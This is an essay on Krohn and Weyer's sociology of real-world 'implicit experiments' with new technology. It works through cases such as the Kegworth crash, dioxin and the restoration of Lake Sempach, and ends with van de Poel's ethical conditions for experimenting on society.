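# Society as a Laboratory: Krohn and Weyer's Real-World Experiments and the Release of New Technology

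## Krohn and Weyer's argument that using a technology also tests it

A real-world experiment (in German, *Realexperiment*) is an intervention outside the laboratory that both applies and produces knowledge. The idea comes from the sociology of science, and its usual examples are dams, nuclear reactors, pesticides and weapons systems. Engineers can only partly test these technologies beforehand. People learn the rest, including some of the ways the technologies do harm, once they are in use. On this view, introducing a new technology is partly an experiment on the society that adopts it, even if nobody calls it one. The description seems to fit advanced AI as well, since companies release AI systems to the public before anyone fully understands their risks.

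The German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made the argument in *Gesellschaft als Labor* (1989), published in the journal *Soziale Welt*, and again in English in *Society as a laboratory* (1994). They had predecessors. Ulrich Beck, who was editing *Soziale Welt* in the aftermath of Chernobyl, had coined the term "risk society" in a 1986 book for a society preoccupied with dangers that its own industry creates. In *Die Entmündigung der Sinne*, Beck (1987) wrote that the previous year's nuclear and chemical disasters had left deep traces even in everyday language. In *Nuclear Power as a Social Experiment*, Weingart and Krohn (1987) had interpreted the Chernobyl accident as a social experiment, and Krohn and Weyer credit that essay with essential parts of their reasoning. In the United States, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger were already describing engineering as social experimentation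 in the context of professional ethics.

### Why the excuse for error stops at the laboratory door

Krohn and Weyer start from scientists' freedom to be wrong. A physicist whose hypothesis fails has done nothing blameworthy. Krohn and Weyer trace this exemption from blame to privileges that kings granted in the 17th century, and they note that it now has the standing of a fundamental right. But they argue that it holds only under two conditions. First, what happens in the laboratory must have practically no effect outside it, either because the researchers can reverse or interrupt their operations or because the effects are too small to matter. Second, a theory must have practically no effect on everyday discourse outside science, and scientists must in principle be able to take it out of circulation if they stop accepting it.

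Krohn and Weyer admit that both conditions are ideals. Laboratory work leaves irreversible traces like any other work, so containment requires only that the damage be small. Darwinism, psychoanalysis and Marxism did not meet the condition on claims at all, because they extended into religion, politics and culture.

Where the conditions roughly hold, science can tolerate more mistakes than any other institution, and Krohn and Weyer think this tolerance explains why modern knowledge has grown so fast. The drawback is that a laboratory result holds only under certain boundary conditions, the surrounding circumstances that the experimenter keeps fixed but that vary in the outside world. If the power fails during an experiment, the physicist can repeat the run without changing the theory, but a theory of how a reactor behaves has to account for power failures.

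To use a laboratory result in society, people must either adapt the laboratory's conditions to society's or change society's practice to suit the laboratory. Either way, using the technology yields knowledge that nobody could have gained otherwise. The builders of the Aswan High Dam in Egypt saw it at most as a complex piece of technology, and people only later saw such dams as experiments with the environment, the climate and the earth's crust. The space shuttle is a less innocent example. By Krohn and Weyer's account, preliminary tests were expensive, so the United States launched it several times before anyone had confirmed that it was reliable enough for manned flight. Those flights then helped justify lower reliability standards, and later crews flew without the ejector seats that the first crews had.

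The argument applies most strongly to safety. A theory of reactor safety describes which chains of failures lead to an accident and how likely each one is. Like any empirical theory, it has to be tested against observable events, and here those events are the accidents it is meant to prevent. In 1975 a serious fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama because someone had used a candle to look for leaks. The previous year's official Reactor Safety Study had not considered burning cable insulation as a possible start of a major accident. Krohn and Weyer cite a 1977 regulator's memorandum reporting that tests that did allow for candle flames then found unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors. East German experts had conceded in 1973 that a nuclear plant's overall risk could be reliably estimated only after many years of carefully collected operating experience.

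If this argument is right, a society that runs reactors is also helping to test the theories behind them, and it suffers the consequences when they are false. Krohn and Weyer call such a society an "experimental society". Officially, though, the operators are only applying verified knowledge, for commercial or other non-scientific reasons. Krohn and Weyer therefore use the term "implicit experiment" for a real-world experiment that its sponsors present to the public as the ordinary use of proven technology. Since these experiments are not contained in a laboratory, scientists should no longer be excused for their errors. Someone has to answer for the risk, which scientists are not used to being asked to do.

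### What counts as an experiment

An obvious worry is that any change in society might now qualify. Krohn and Weyer, whose English term is "real-life experiment", try to block this with a definition. Experimental research requires:

1. a theoretical design, with hypotheses about future events;
2. a situation that can test those hypotheses, which includes knowledge of the relevant boundary conditions, controlled variation of parameters and arrangements for observing the effects;
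3. an organised research process within a network of scientific institutions.

The three must come together in a coordinated way, but no single actor has to supply them all. A navy or an electricity company can therefore take part in an experiment without doing any science itself. Outside the laboratory the requirement of control always suffers, because researchers lose some or all of their hold on the boundary conditions and can vary less. (In a later book, *Realexperimente* (2005), Groß, Hoffmann-Riem and Krohn deny that this makes such experiments a deficient version of laboratory ones.)

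The definition excludes most social change. Where there is no organised research process, Krohn and Weyer prefer to speak of "hazardous evolutionary changes". They also allow for intermediate cases, where scientists monitor a dangerous development already under way and redescribe it as a risky experiment, partly to make the people causing it feel responsible. Many of their own examples seem to be intermediate cases.

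They sort those examples into four types: accidents in complex installations, the improvement of prototypes, long-term cumulative effects, and non-linear effects.

### The Kegworth crash

Krohn and Weyer's fullest example of an accident in a complex installation is the British Midland flight from London to Belfast that crashed near Kegworth, in Leicestershire, on 8 January 1989. Relying on press reports from the days after the crash, they describe an unforeseeable coupling of three failures. One engine of the Boeing 737-400 caught fire. The fire-warning system, apparently miswired, led the pilot to shut down the healthy engine. The crew also failed to double-check the warning. They give the death toll as 44.

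Much of this is wrong. Trimble (1990), in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, the official British investigation, found the fire-warning wiring correct. No warning of any kind sounded on the flight deck when the trouble began, so there was no false warning to double-check. As the aircraft climbed through 28,300 feet, the outer panel of one fan blade broke off in the left engine. The engine went into a series of compressor stalls, or breakdowns in its airflow. The airframe shuddered, and smoke and fumes reached the pilots. The commander got no clear indication from the engine instruments. He suspected the right engine because he thought the smoke was coming forward from the cabin, which, from what he knew of the air conditioning, pointed to that engine. The first officer started to name the left engine, then named the right. Nineteen seconds after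 the vibration began, the commander told him to throttle back the right engine.

The crew had just disconnected the autothrottle when it happened to be reducing power slightly, and the reduction let the damaged left engine recover from its stalls. The shuddering stopped just as the right throttle closed, which persuaded both pilots that the right engine was the damaged one. About two minutes after the first vibration they shut it down and headed for East Midlands Airport on the left engine. That engine lost power abruptly 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, and a fire warning sounded only then. The aircraft hit the embankment of the M1 motorway. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died, and 74 of the 79 survivors were seriously injured.

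So the miswired safety device has to be left out of the account. Oddly, the argument is stronger without it, because the investigators found two other things that Krohn and Weyer could not have known from the newspapers.

The aircraft had a new electronic engine display, and the airline's pilots did not yet have access to a flight simulator with that display. A pilot was therefore likely to see abnormal readings on it for the first time in the air, while an engine was failing. The airline could learn how crews would read the display in an emergency only when one occurred.

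The other concerns the blade. To certify the engine, a more powerful variant of the CFM56, the manufacturer had relied on running engines fitted with strain gauges in a test cell at sea level, as American manufacturers normally did. It needed a special adjustable nozzle to reach the required fan speeds on the ground without overdriving the engine's core, and this made the airflow through the fan unlike that at high altitude. The manufacturer and the authorities believed that any dangerous vibration would still show up on the ground in a weaker form, in which case they would test further. They saw no sign of one, so nobody ran an instrumented engine in flight or in an altitude chamber.

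Even the crash did not overturn this belief. The first conclusion was that blade 17 had suffered small, sharp surface damage and that the failure was isolated. Then fan blades broke on two more 737-400s, one operated by Dan-Air and one by British Midland, and comparison of the fractures showed a fault common to the engine variant. The manufacturer then tested blades with strain gauges on the ground and in flight. On the ground, vibration never produced more than half the stress at which fatigue sets in. In flight, at the variant's rated climb power, it produced about 80 per cent, and it was worst between 25,000 and 30,000 feet, where the Kegworth blade had failed. Blades vary enough that some might have exceeded the limit, and the manufacturer chose to redesign them.

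Trimble concluded that only tests in the real operating environment can reliably establish such stresses, which is nearly Krohn and Weyer's thesis. He also concluded that a flight test of this kind during certification would have revealed the vibration and kept the engine out of service until someone had fixed it, and he recommended making such tests compulsory. This second conclusion somewhat weakens the thesis, because an instrumented test flight without passengers could have exposed the fault that the ground laboratory could not. Kegworth therefore supports the claim that some faults can be found only outside the laboratory, but not the claim that they can be found only through public use. The passengers became part of the test because of an earlier decision about how much testing was enough.

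### Aegis, dioxin and the ozone hole

Krohn and Weyer's example of the improvement of prototypes is Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against simultaneous attack by large numbers of aircraft, missiles and vessels. In this case it is harder to say what prior trial would have been enough. By their account, Aegis failed to hit six of 16 targets in the first demonstration of its software. Its first chance in combat came in March 1986 against Libya, which used missiles made by America's allies. The software could not identify them because its designers had prepared it for a confrontation with Soviet technology. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew took for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat information centre had reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's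 data tapes showed that it was ascending.

Investigators said the Aegis system had worked properly and blamed human error. Krohn and Weyer answer that a badly built interface is also a human error, made by designers who lacked reliable data on how crews and machines behave together under real conditions. That seems right, and in this case the missing data were about frightened people in a crowded waterway, which an exercise can only partly imitate. Krohn and Weyer weaken their case by also blaming Aegis for the deaths of 37 sailors on the USS Stark in 1987, because by their own account the Stark was relying on a different and less advanced system.

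Cumulative effects involve substances more than machines. Small doses act on people over years, or residues build up in soil and water, and the harm arises from the interaction of the substance with a complicated environment. A laboratory can hold neither the environment nor the number of people that a long-term study needs. Krohn and Weyer's main example is dioxin, an unwanted by-product in herbicides and wood preservatives that came onto the market around 1950. They give this chronology:

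- 1949: workers develop chloracne, a severe skin disease, after an accident at a Monsanto plant in West Virginia and under normal production at the German firm Boehringer in Hamburg. A Hamburg scientist later traces the disease to dioxin, which harms a rabbit's ear in a solution of 0.001 per cent.
- 1957: Boehringer, having changed its process to produce much less dioxin, informs the other manufacturers worldwide of the danger and the remedy. At the American firm Dow the letter is "filed and forgotten".
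- 1961 and 1962: researchers find psychological disorders among workers, and the first reports of chloracne among customers arrive.
- 1961 to 1970: American forces spray Agent Orange, a herbicide mixture containing dioxin, in Vietnam. Data that American experts collected during the war point to environmental damage and birth defects.
- 1963 to 1976: accidents occur at plants in the Netherlands, Grenoble, Derbyshire and finally Seveso in Italy.

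In 1970 Samuel Epstein, who had chaired a federal panel on pesticides and birth defects, warned that continued use of the herbicides amounted to a large-scale human experiment. Krohn and Weyer comment that his warning described what was actually happening. When a legal brief later accused Dow of having done no research on long-term exposure, they respond that the exposure itself was the research.

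It is a good line, but only half of the history supports it. Before 1957 the manufacturers did not know what they were making, and they found out from the damage to workers' skin. From 1957 they had a letter describing the hazard and a cleaner process. There was still plenty to learn about dioxin, as Krohn and Weyer say, but from then on negligence, rather than ignorance, explains why production by the old process kept growing. Krohn and Weyer treat irresponsible conduct as secondary because the basic dilemma would remain without it. For dioxin, such conduct seems to explain most of what happened after the first decade.

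The definition is harder to apply when effects are non-linear. In a system whose results feed back into it, such as the atmosphere, researchers cannot predict the future course even from strictly deterministic laws, so they look for surprises. Krohn and Weyer's example is the ozone hole. Nobody released ozone-destroying gases in order to study the atmosphere, and the hypotheses came largely after the intervention. There was organised research, however, and Krohn and Weyer cite the Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment, which began in 1987 and involved, by their count, 150 groups of scientists. They also discuss a forest fire that a thunderstorm started on the border of California and Oregon in 1987. Meteorologists used it to check the theory of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke might cause after a nuclear war, and measured a temperature drop of 20°C compared with unaffected areas. Krohn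 and Weyer grant that the case is doubtful, but say they see no strict line in principle between induced experiments and natural disturbances. The definition excludes little if a thunderstorm can count as the intervention.

### Can anyone learn from a hypothesis that nobody stated?

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, had raised a related objection in 1988. An experimenter learns by comparing a result with a prediction. In what people call social experiments, Wynne argued, the assumptions under test are "neither stated, nor even recognised", so by definition they cannot be subject to feedback and social learning.

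Krohn and Weyer reply that Wynne conflates two situations. Sometimes an assumption is implicit even for the experts, which is Wynne's concern. In other cases the experts know quite well what they are testing, and the public finds out only after an accident. Krohn and Weyer say that most of their own cases are of the second kind, with a well-defined research design and a deliberate strategy of learning by implementation.

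Krohn and Weyer's evidence for this reply is uneven. It is strongest for a set of radiation tests that they take from a 1986 congressional report. Between 1963 and 1965, at a reactor testing station in Idaho, researchers funded by the US Atomic Energy Commission tracked radioactive iodine from the air to pasture, then to cows, and then to people who drank the milk. They changed the design from one test to the next. The tests meet all three parts of the definition, but their sponsors kept them from the public, and they have little in common with the launch of an aircraft or a weedkiller.

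Kegworth is a contrasting case. Krohn and Weyer interpret the Boeing's routine flights as an implicit experiment, designed to test the engine under realistic conditions and to examine hypotheses about emergency measures. They can point to incidents with the same family of engines in 1987 and 1988, and to an official recommendation against flying in cold, humid air. But Trimble found nothing like an experimental design for the vibration that broke the blade. The manufacturer and the authorities thought that question was closed, which is the situation Wynne had in mind.

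Still, people did learn from it. After three blades had broken, the investigators used flight recorders, fracture surfaces and a comparison with the two later engines to uncover the mistaken belief about sea-level testing. "By definition" is therefore too strong. An assumption that nobody recognised beforehand can be discovered afterwards if someone has kept the evidence and has the job of examining it. In the dioxin case, nobody at Dow acted on a written warning. How much a society learns from its implicit experiments may depend less on whether a hypothesis came first than on who is obliged to investigate, and to listen, when something goes wrong.

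Krohn and Weyer conclude more broadly that experimentation in and with society has become unavoidable. A ban on all plainly unlawful research would not remove the dilemma, they argue, since whole branches of research would have to close if scientists gave up acting on the outside world. In their view, scientists who do act on it can no longer blame human failure or unforeseeable disturbances when things go wrong, because such excuses point to a weakness in their discipline, which has to build those conditions into its models. Society will increasingly negotiate the terms on which anyone may experiment in it and on it. The 1989 article likewise uses its cases to bring out legal problems, decision dilemmas and the conditions of negotiation. Krohn and Weyer expressly decline to discuss which institutions should conduct the negotiations and which laws would have to change to redistribute the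 responsibility.

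## Gross, Hoffmann-Riem and Krohn on designing experiments openly

Krohn returned to experiments on society in *Realexperimente* (2005), written with the sociologist Matthias Gross (Groß in German) and the environmental scientist Holger Hoffmann-Riem. The book is more hopeful than the 1989 article, which had diagnosed implicit experiments. The three hold that experiments outside the laboratory are not deficient, and that people can run them openly and well if they arrange beforehand to learn from what goes wrong.

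Much of the change of position comes from a change of purpose. A physicist in a laboratory is trying out an idea, whereas people who restore a lake want a clean lake and seek new knowledge only as a means to it. Usually they have to act before they have that knowledge. Gross and colleagues reject both waiting until every factor is certain, by which time it may be too late, and acting as if all the consequences could be foreseen. They think people can know a good deal about what they do not know, and that trying something out is the most effective way to correct oneself.

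Gross, Hoffmann-Riem and Krohn argue for openness mainly on grounds of legitimacy. An experiment that outsiders have to live with needs their acceptance, and scientific curiosity is not enough to win it. The people affected should therefore have a say in the aims and the design. Even then, they promise only that people will learn, not that the project will always succeed.

### Two axes and four ideal types

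To place real-world experiments among other kinds, Groß and colleagues sort experimental activity along two axes. One runs from producing knowledge to applying it. The other runs from boundary conditions that people control to boundary conditions that they have to accept as the situation supplies them. The corners give four ideal types:

| | Producing knowledge | Applying knowledge |
|---|---|---|
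| **Controlled boundary conditions** | Laboratory experiment | Technical implementation |
| **Situation-specific boundary conditions** | Field observation | Ecological implementation |

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher isolates a process, changes something and can repeat the run. A field observer describes a particular place in all its complexity without intervening. A technical implementation, such as a factory, uses knowledge that experts accept and others have already tried, under conditions the operator has built. An ecological implementation uses the same sort of knowledge in an open environment.

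Many undertakings fall between the four types at the corners of the diagram. A pilot plant lies between the laboratory and the factory, because its builders understand the basic process but not what happens at full scale. Real-world experiments sit in the middle because they combine features of all four types, with only some conditions under control. These placements are impressionistic, and the authors say that their diagram doesn't measure anything. The diagram is also looser than Krohn and Weyer's three-part definition, since it does not require an organised research process.

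The law requires a high degree of reliability from implementations, on the right-hand side of the table, and the highest from technical installations. Groß and colleagues note that this makes operators less willing to disclose risks, and even to perceive dangers, than complex installations require. This helps explain why the experiments Krohn and Weyer described in 1989 were implicit, since an operator who has to promise that a technology is proven can hardly announce that its use is also a test.

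### The learning cycle

Recursive learning, the repeated cycle in which what people observe after one intervention shapes the next, is the core of the proposal. The authors derived their version of the cycle from interviews, meeting notes and archives. In simplified form it runs as follows:

1. People intervene in a system and observe what happens.
2. The observation departs from what they expected, which is a surprise.
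3. They revise their knowledge, if necessary with laboratory studies or with results from similar cases elsewhere.
4. They renegotiate their interests, especially if the surprise has shifted the costs or risks from one group to another.
5. They bring the new knowledge and the new balance of interests into line. The authors call this step accommodation, a term from the Chicago sociologists Robert Park and Ernest Burgess for something between passive adjustment and changing things at will.
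6. They intervene again.

The second step needs more than an odd event. Groß and colleagues take their concept of surprise from the ecologist C. S. Holling, for whom it occurs when "perceived reality departs qualitatively from expectation". If nobody expects anything, nothing can depart from it. And since groups expect different things, a surprise always belongs to somebody. As the anthropologist Michael Thompson put it, whenever something unexpected happens there is always someone who "saw it coming". (Gross later gave the theme a book of its own, *Ignorance and Surprise*, in 2010.)

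The expectation need not be explicit. It can come from habit, and an analyst can sometimes reconstruct it afterwards. This partly answers Wynne's complaint that nobody can learn from unstated assumptions. But a surprise is much easier to deny if the expectation was vague. A numerical forecast makes denial harder, as the restoration of a Swiss lake shows.

### Lake Sempach

Lake Sempach covers 16 square kilometres in the canton of Lucerne. Between 1951 and 1983 the number of pigs around it tripled, and households began using phosphate detergents. Phosphorus feeds algae, and when the algae die, their decay uses up the oxygen in the deep water. Groß and colleagues report that the lake held less than 15 milligrams of phosphorus per cubic metre in 1954 and about 30 by 1966–67, the level Switzerland set as its quality target in 1975.

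The first intervention, building sewage plants, was largely complete by 1975, but phosphorus then rose to nearly 100 milligrams instead of falling as expected. In 1976 the canton asked EAWAG, the federal water research institute, for advice. In its 1979 report, the institute estimated that about 15 tonnes of phosphorus were entering the lake each year and forecast that, at this rate, the concentration would settle at around 300 milligrams. It recommended cutting the inflow substantially and treating the lake itself, with the aim of reaching 20 to 30 milligrams within ten years.

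The communities could either drain phosphorus-rich water from the bottom of the lake through a pipe or pump in oxygen. At a public hearing, a professional fisherman opposed the pipe, saying that the lake did not need an artificial bowel outlet and that the cold water would kill the poplars along the outflow. René Gächter, EAWAG's lake scientist, suspected a selfish motive because the man hung his plankton net in that stream, but also called him an honest observer of the environment. The communities chose to pump in oxygen.

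They had good scientific reasons to expect it to work. Research in the 1930s and 1940s had shown that iron in oxygen-rich mud binds phosphorus and releases it when the oxygen runs out. EAWAG had confirmed this in the laboratory with mud from Lake Sempach. Results from the neighbouring Lake Baldegg, which had received the same equipment in 1982, also seemed to support it, since the lake's annual loss of phosphorus had risen from three tonnes to seven.

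The Sempach aeration plant started in July 1984, and from 1985 the oxygen level in the deep water rarely fell below the target. But the phosphorus did not respond. Gächter found that only 20 per cent of the phosphorus that sank to the bottom stayed there. The deep water had gained 15.8 tonnes of phosphorus over an average summer before aeration and gained 13.8 tonnes afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. He later said that he was bewildered at first.

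To find out why, he took cores of mud from the deepest point. Only the top layer contained oxygen. Each year's dead algae buried the previous layer, their decay used up oxygen faster than the water could replace it, and the phosphorus escaped again. The early laboratory work had missed this because no fresh algae fell on the mud in the jars and the classic experiment had lasted only 152 days. When Gächter and his colleagues ran theirs for longer, phosphorus began to escape after about 220 days, even with oxygen present. Adding fresh sediment increased the release. The explanation also fitted Lake Baldegg, where from 1985 the annual loss had dropped back to three tonnes. The trial there had looked successful for about three years, long enough to support the decision at Sempach.

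That left the inflow, where measurements for 1984–86 showed that less phosphorus was now coming from sewage but twice as much from farms, so the total had not fallen. Soil scientists had thought such an increase from farms nearly impossible. In 1972 Gächter himself had co-written the leading Swiss review, which called soil an effective barrier that kept phosphorus from washing out. The theory behind that view came from experiments with latex beads and sieved sand, and it implied that phosphorus would sink about 40 centimetres in a century. But real soil has worm burrows, and in a field test in the 1990s, liquid manure reached a drainpipe a metre down in under five minutes. English agronomists had described such channels in 1882, but their successors had forgotten the finding.

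The farmers' interests now had to change along with the science. After about 300,000 fish died in the summer of 1984, the nearby town of Sursee had banned fertiliser near the shore. Some farmers had fought the ban, but the federal court had ruled against them. From 1999 a new project instead paid farmers 15 francs for each kilogram of phosphorus they did not spread. In spring 2003 the lake's phosphorus level fell below 30 milligrams for the first time since the 1960s. This was nearly 25 years after the report, rather than the hoped-for ten.

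The lake project is a very good example of learning from a surprise, but a weaker one of designing an experiment. Groß and colleagues write in the chapter on the lake that nobody slipped into this experiment unawares, and in their conclusion that its experimental status emerged only gradually. The second description seems more accurate. Everyone was so sure aeration would work that nobody measured the inflows between 1979 and 1984, although those figures were needed for a full comparison of the lake before and after. Gächter could detect the failure because the forecast was definite and monitoring continued, mainly to keep the plant running properly.

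The recovery is also hard to explain, because the yearly inflow fell only from about 15 tonnes to about 12 between 1977 and 1997. As late as 1996 EAWAG expected the lake to settle at about 65 milligrams, but the level fell far below that. This was also a surprise, though a welcome one, and Groß and colleagues do not pursue it. They do concede that a real-world experiment alone seldom reveals the cause of a surprise, which is why they want laboratory work alongside it.

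### Mkwaja Ranch

People at Mkwaja Ranch in Tanzania also learned a lot, but this did not save the project. Amboni, a Swiss-British sisal company, set up the ranch in the early 1950s on 462 square kilometres of land infested with tsetse flies, which carry a disease fatal to cattle. Its managers trusted a new drug to control the disease and expected no other serious trouble. The disease persisted, and scrub unexpectedly spread over the pasture. According to Groß and colleagues, people on the ranch regarded such problems as normal for decades. The managers looked for a remedy to each problem but seldom asked whether intensive ranching could work there at all.

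The ranch's managers could also lose what they had learned. By the early 1970s they had worked out that large herds were making the animals ill, and they reduced them. In 1988 a new manager took over without the close handover his predecessors had had, and he built the herd up again. The ranch closed in 2000. Groß and colleagues conclude that recursive learning reaches its limits when earlier steps are irreversible over long periods, since learning could not change the ranch's location in tsetse country.

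### Participants or subjects?

The idea that a society can experiment on itself is older than both the book and the 1989 article. *Society as experiment* (Gross and Krohn, 2005) traces it to the sociologists who worked in Chicago from the 1890s. Albion Small, the first professor in the University of Chicago's sociology department, wrote in 1921 that "all life is experimentation". He observed that social scientists, unlike laboratory scientists, mostly find their experiments already arranged for them. Taken literally, Small's phrase makes any trial and error an experiment, and Gross and Krohn agree that it needs narrowing.

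Gross and Krohn find a more usable version in Jane Addams's work. In 1889 she co-founded Hull-House, a settlement house where educated people went to live in a poor part of Chicago to improve conditions there. She described many of its projects as experiments, including an attempt to replace alcohol with soft drinks. In Gross and Krohn's reading, the people involved were participants in these experiments rather than subjects, and they tested assumptions about social life under conditions they partly controlled.

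Addams nevertheless disliked the phrase "sociological laboratory", and wrote in 1910 that a settlement should be "much more human and spontaneous" than that. Her contemporary Charles Henderson had reported in 1899 that settlement workers resented the idea that they ran a place where inquisitive investigators practised vivisection to test their theories. He considered the objection fair, but he still wanted exact science in the settlements and thought that the people who worked there did it best. Addams used the word "experiment" freely, so the complaint is about the laboratory, with its scientist looking in from outside.

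Still, "taking part" can mean very little. Gross and Krohn count all social groups, "from planners to sufferers", as participant observers to some degree. By that standard, the passengers on the Kegworth flight were participants too. But they did not know there was an experiment to refuse, while a Chicagoan who disliked the soft drinks could go back to beer.

One case in the 2005 book comes closer to Addams's practice, and it is also in Chicago. At Montrose Point, a park on Lake Michigan, park users helped shape the design and joined in the work. Walkers, birdwatchers and volunteers made many of the first observations, and the negotiations led to the preservation of a hedge that attracted rare birds. Groß and colleagues say that only this one of the book's four cases, which also include German waste disposal, began as an openly negotiated experiment. In the others, people accepted that they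 were experimenting only after things had gone wrong. The open design that the book recommends is therefore mostly a proposal.

### Hazards without reserves

Lessons from parks and lakes may not apply to reactors or pesticides. After mentioning secret military trials and abuses in medicine, Groß and colleagues remark that most examples today are probably found where there are enough reserves to adapt and where people can use what they learn in later applications. This may well be true, but it also means that Groß and colleagues picked the easier cases. The operators at Lake Sempach could have switched off any of their plants, and the failure of aeration wasted money and time. After a reactor accident, or once a persistent poison has spread through the soil, people have far fewer ways to adapt. In the book's typology, unexpected events in a technical installation directly affect the outside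 world only in catastrophic accidents. Those accidents were a large part of what worried Krohn and Weyer, and the book mostly sets them aside.

Some of its advice carries over to dangerous technologies. Anyone introducing one could state beforehand what they expect, in numbers where possible, take measurements before they start, and make somebody responsible for noticing when the expectation fails. Trying the technology in one place first is also sensible, although Lake Baldegg shows that a pilot can give misleading results for years. The permission to go ahead does not carry over. Groß and colleagues conclude that, in a dynamic society, trying things out in readiness to learn carries the smallest risks in the end. This is plausible for a lake that someone can stop aerating, but they give no evidence that it holds for a technology whose first serious failure cannot be undone.

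A related practice in Germany is the *Reallabor*, or real-world laboratory. The term covers both research projects in which scientists and residents try out changes together and temporary trials of new technology under relaxed rules, which English speakers usually call regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox that departs from existing law needs a legal basis, often an experimentation clause (*Experimentierklausel*), which lets an authority permit exceptions to a statute for a limited time. Such a clause at least requires the experimenter to declare the trial, but it does not by itself ensure that anyone has stated what they expect to happen or that the people affected have a say.

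## When experimenting on a society is permissible, and whether the word helps

Doctors may not try out a treatment on people who have not agreed to it. If engineers also experiment on people, the same rule would seem to apply to them. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger drew this conclusion in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983). They described engineering as social experimentation and proposed informed consent as the main test of whether it is acceptable. People give informed consent when they agree to take part in an experiment knowing what it involves.

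The textbook chapter *Technology in Society*, which presents engineering in the same way, opens with the Titanic. People believed the ship was practically unsinkable. British regulations, which did not foresee a vessel of that size, required lifeboat places for only 825 of the 3,547 people it could carry. On its first voyage, 1,522 of the 2,227 people on board died. There are theories about a coal fire and brittle steel, but on this account the most important fact is that two-thirds of the people on board had no "safe exit", meaning a way to escape harm if the product fails. They also had not given informed consent, because nobody had told them that the ship's safety was a hypothesis.

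### Who would have to consent

The Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, agrees that new technologies are experiments on society but thinks informed consent is the wrong test for them. It can be very hard to find everyone a technology might affect, let alone ask them. Even if everyone were asked, each person would hold a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else, a point he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Medicine mostly avoids this problem because patients bear their risks individually. People can likewise avoid sunscreen that contains nanoparticles, but nobody can individually decline the risk of a meltdown at a nearby nuclear plant. Consent also depends on information that may not exist. Clinical researchers usually know at least which effects are possible, while some risks of a new technology may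 be entirely unknown.

Martin and Schinzinger partly anticipated this difficulty. When the individuals affected are hard to identify, they would accept consent from a group representing people with similar interests and exposure to the risk, as long as the information a rational person would need is widely available. Van de Poel replies that they leave it unclear whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, one member can again veto the experiment. If a majority is enough, he doubts that this is still informed consent, though he thinks it may be a legitimate way of respecting people's autonomy.

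His point about missing information seems weaker than the one about vetoes. Nobody could have warned the Kegworth passengers about the fan blades, but the airline could have told them that its pilots had no simulator with the new engine display. In the dioxin case, Dow had the information in its files. People can also agree to a risk that nobody understands, as long as they are told this.

### The control dilemma

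A more obvious way to protect people, working out a technology's effects before releasing it, often fails. David Collingridge explained why in 1980 with the control dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what it will do to society. Once they know, it may be so entrenched that they can hardly change it.

Van de Poel observes that most attempts to escape it have tried to improve prediction. He thinks this is worth doing but expects surprises to remain, and he worries that prediction draws attention to thrilling but very unlikely scenarios. His example is "grey goo", Eric Drexler's 1986 scenario in which self-replicating nanorobots consume all the matter on the planet. Drexler later conceded that it was improbable and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

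Van de Poel's alternative is to introduce a technology gradually, watch for social effects as they emerge, and use what people learn to change the technology or how they introduce it. He borrows from Karl Popper, who wanted reformers to try changes in a limited part of society and learn from their errors, and from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought planners usually have to "muddle through" in small steps.

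This eases the dilemma without removing it. Gradual introduction helps if the harm shows up while the technology is still easy to change, but the first reports of chloracne among customers came about a decade after the dioxin-contaminated products went on sale. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek have also described a moral version of the dilemma, which *Technology in Society* illustrates with privacy. By the time people know what a technology has done, it may have changed the values by which they judge it. Before mobile phones had cameras, most live music venues banned photography. Concertgoers have since grown used to the cameras, which may affect whether they think their privacy has been harmed.

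### Sixteen conditions

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have not operated it enough to assess its benefits and risks from experience. By this definition, Google Glass was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. People have run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years but have very little experience of storing waste that must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years.

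To decide when such an experiment is acceptable, he started from four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out for medical ethics: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy, and justice. He then went through three sets of rules for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, which responded to Nazi experiments; the 2013 Helsinki Declaration, the international code for medical research; and the approval criteria in the 2009 Common Rule, the US regulation on human-subject research. He labelled each article with the principle or principles behind it, grouped articles that made similar demands, and considered how far each demand still made sense for a technology.

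The four principles covered nearly all the obligations. The rest concerned who has to carry out the duties, so he added a label for responsibility. He found nothing specific about justice in the Nuremberg Code and suggests that even the basic principles of research ethics may develop over time.

Van de Poel kept some medical rules almost unchanged in his list, but he had to weaken or replace others. The Nuremberg Code rules out experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable people. He asks only that risks be contained as far as reasonably possible, because experimental technology may always cause unknown harm. The medical codes also require the benefits to justify the risks. Nobody can weigh benefits and risks that are unknown, so he requires only a reasonable expectation of some social benefit. Because a technology usually has no single trained experimenter, he replaces the requirement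 for qualified researchers with a requirement for a clear division of responsibilities.

The result is this list:

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| **Non-maleficence** | 1. No other reasonable means of learning about risks and benefits<br>2. Monitoring of data and risks, with attention to privacy<br>3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop the experiment<br>4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Conscious scaling up, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more<br>6. A flexible set-up that avoids lock-in to the technology<br>7. No undermining of resilience, the capacity to cope with the unexpected |
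| **Beneficence** | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefits<br>9. Clear responsibilities for every stage, including stopping |
| **Autonomy** | 10. Informed subjects<br>11. Approval by democratically legitimised bodies<br>12. Influence for the subjects over every stage, including stopping<br>13. Ability of subjects to withdraw |
| **Justice** | 14. Exclusion of vulnerable people, or extra protection or particular benefit for them<br>15. A fair distribution of hazards and benefits<br>16. Reversibility of harm or, failing that, compensation |

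The Helsinki Declaration requires researchers to register a study in a public database and to publish its results. Neither requirement has a counterpart here, which is a loss if the point of experimenting is to learn. A duty to publish might have brought the dioxin warning to doctors and customers, instead of leaving it with the manufacturers.

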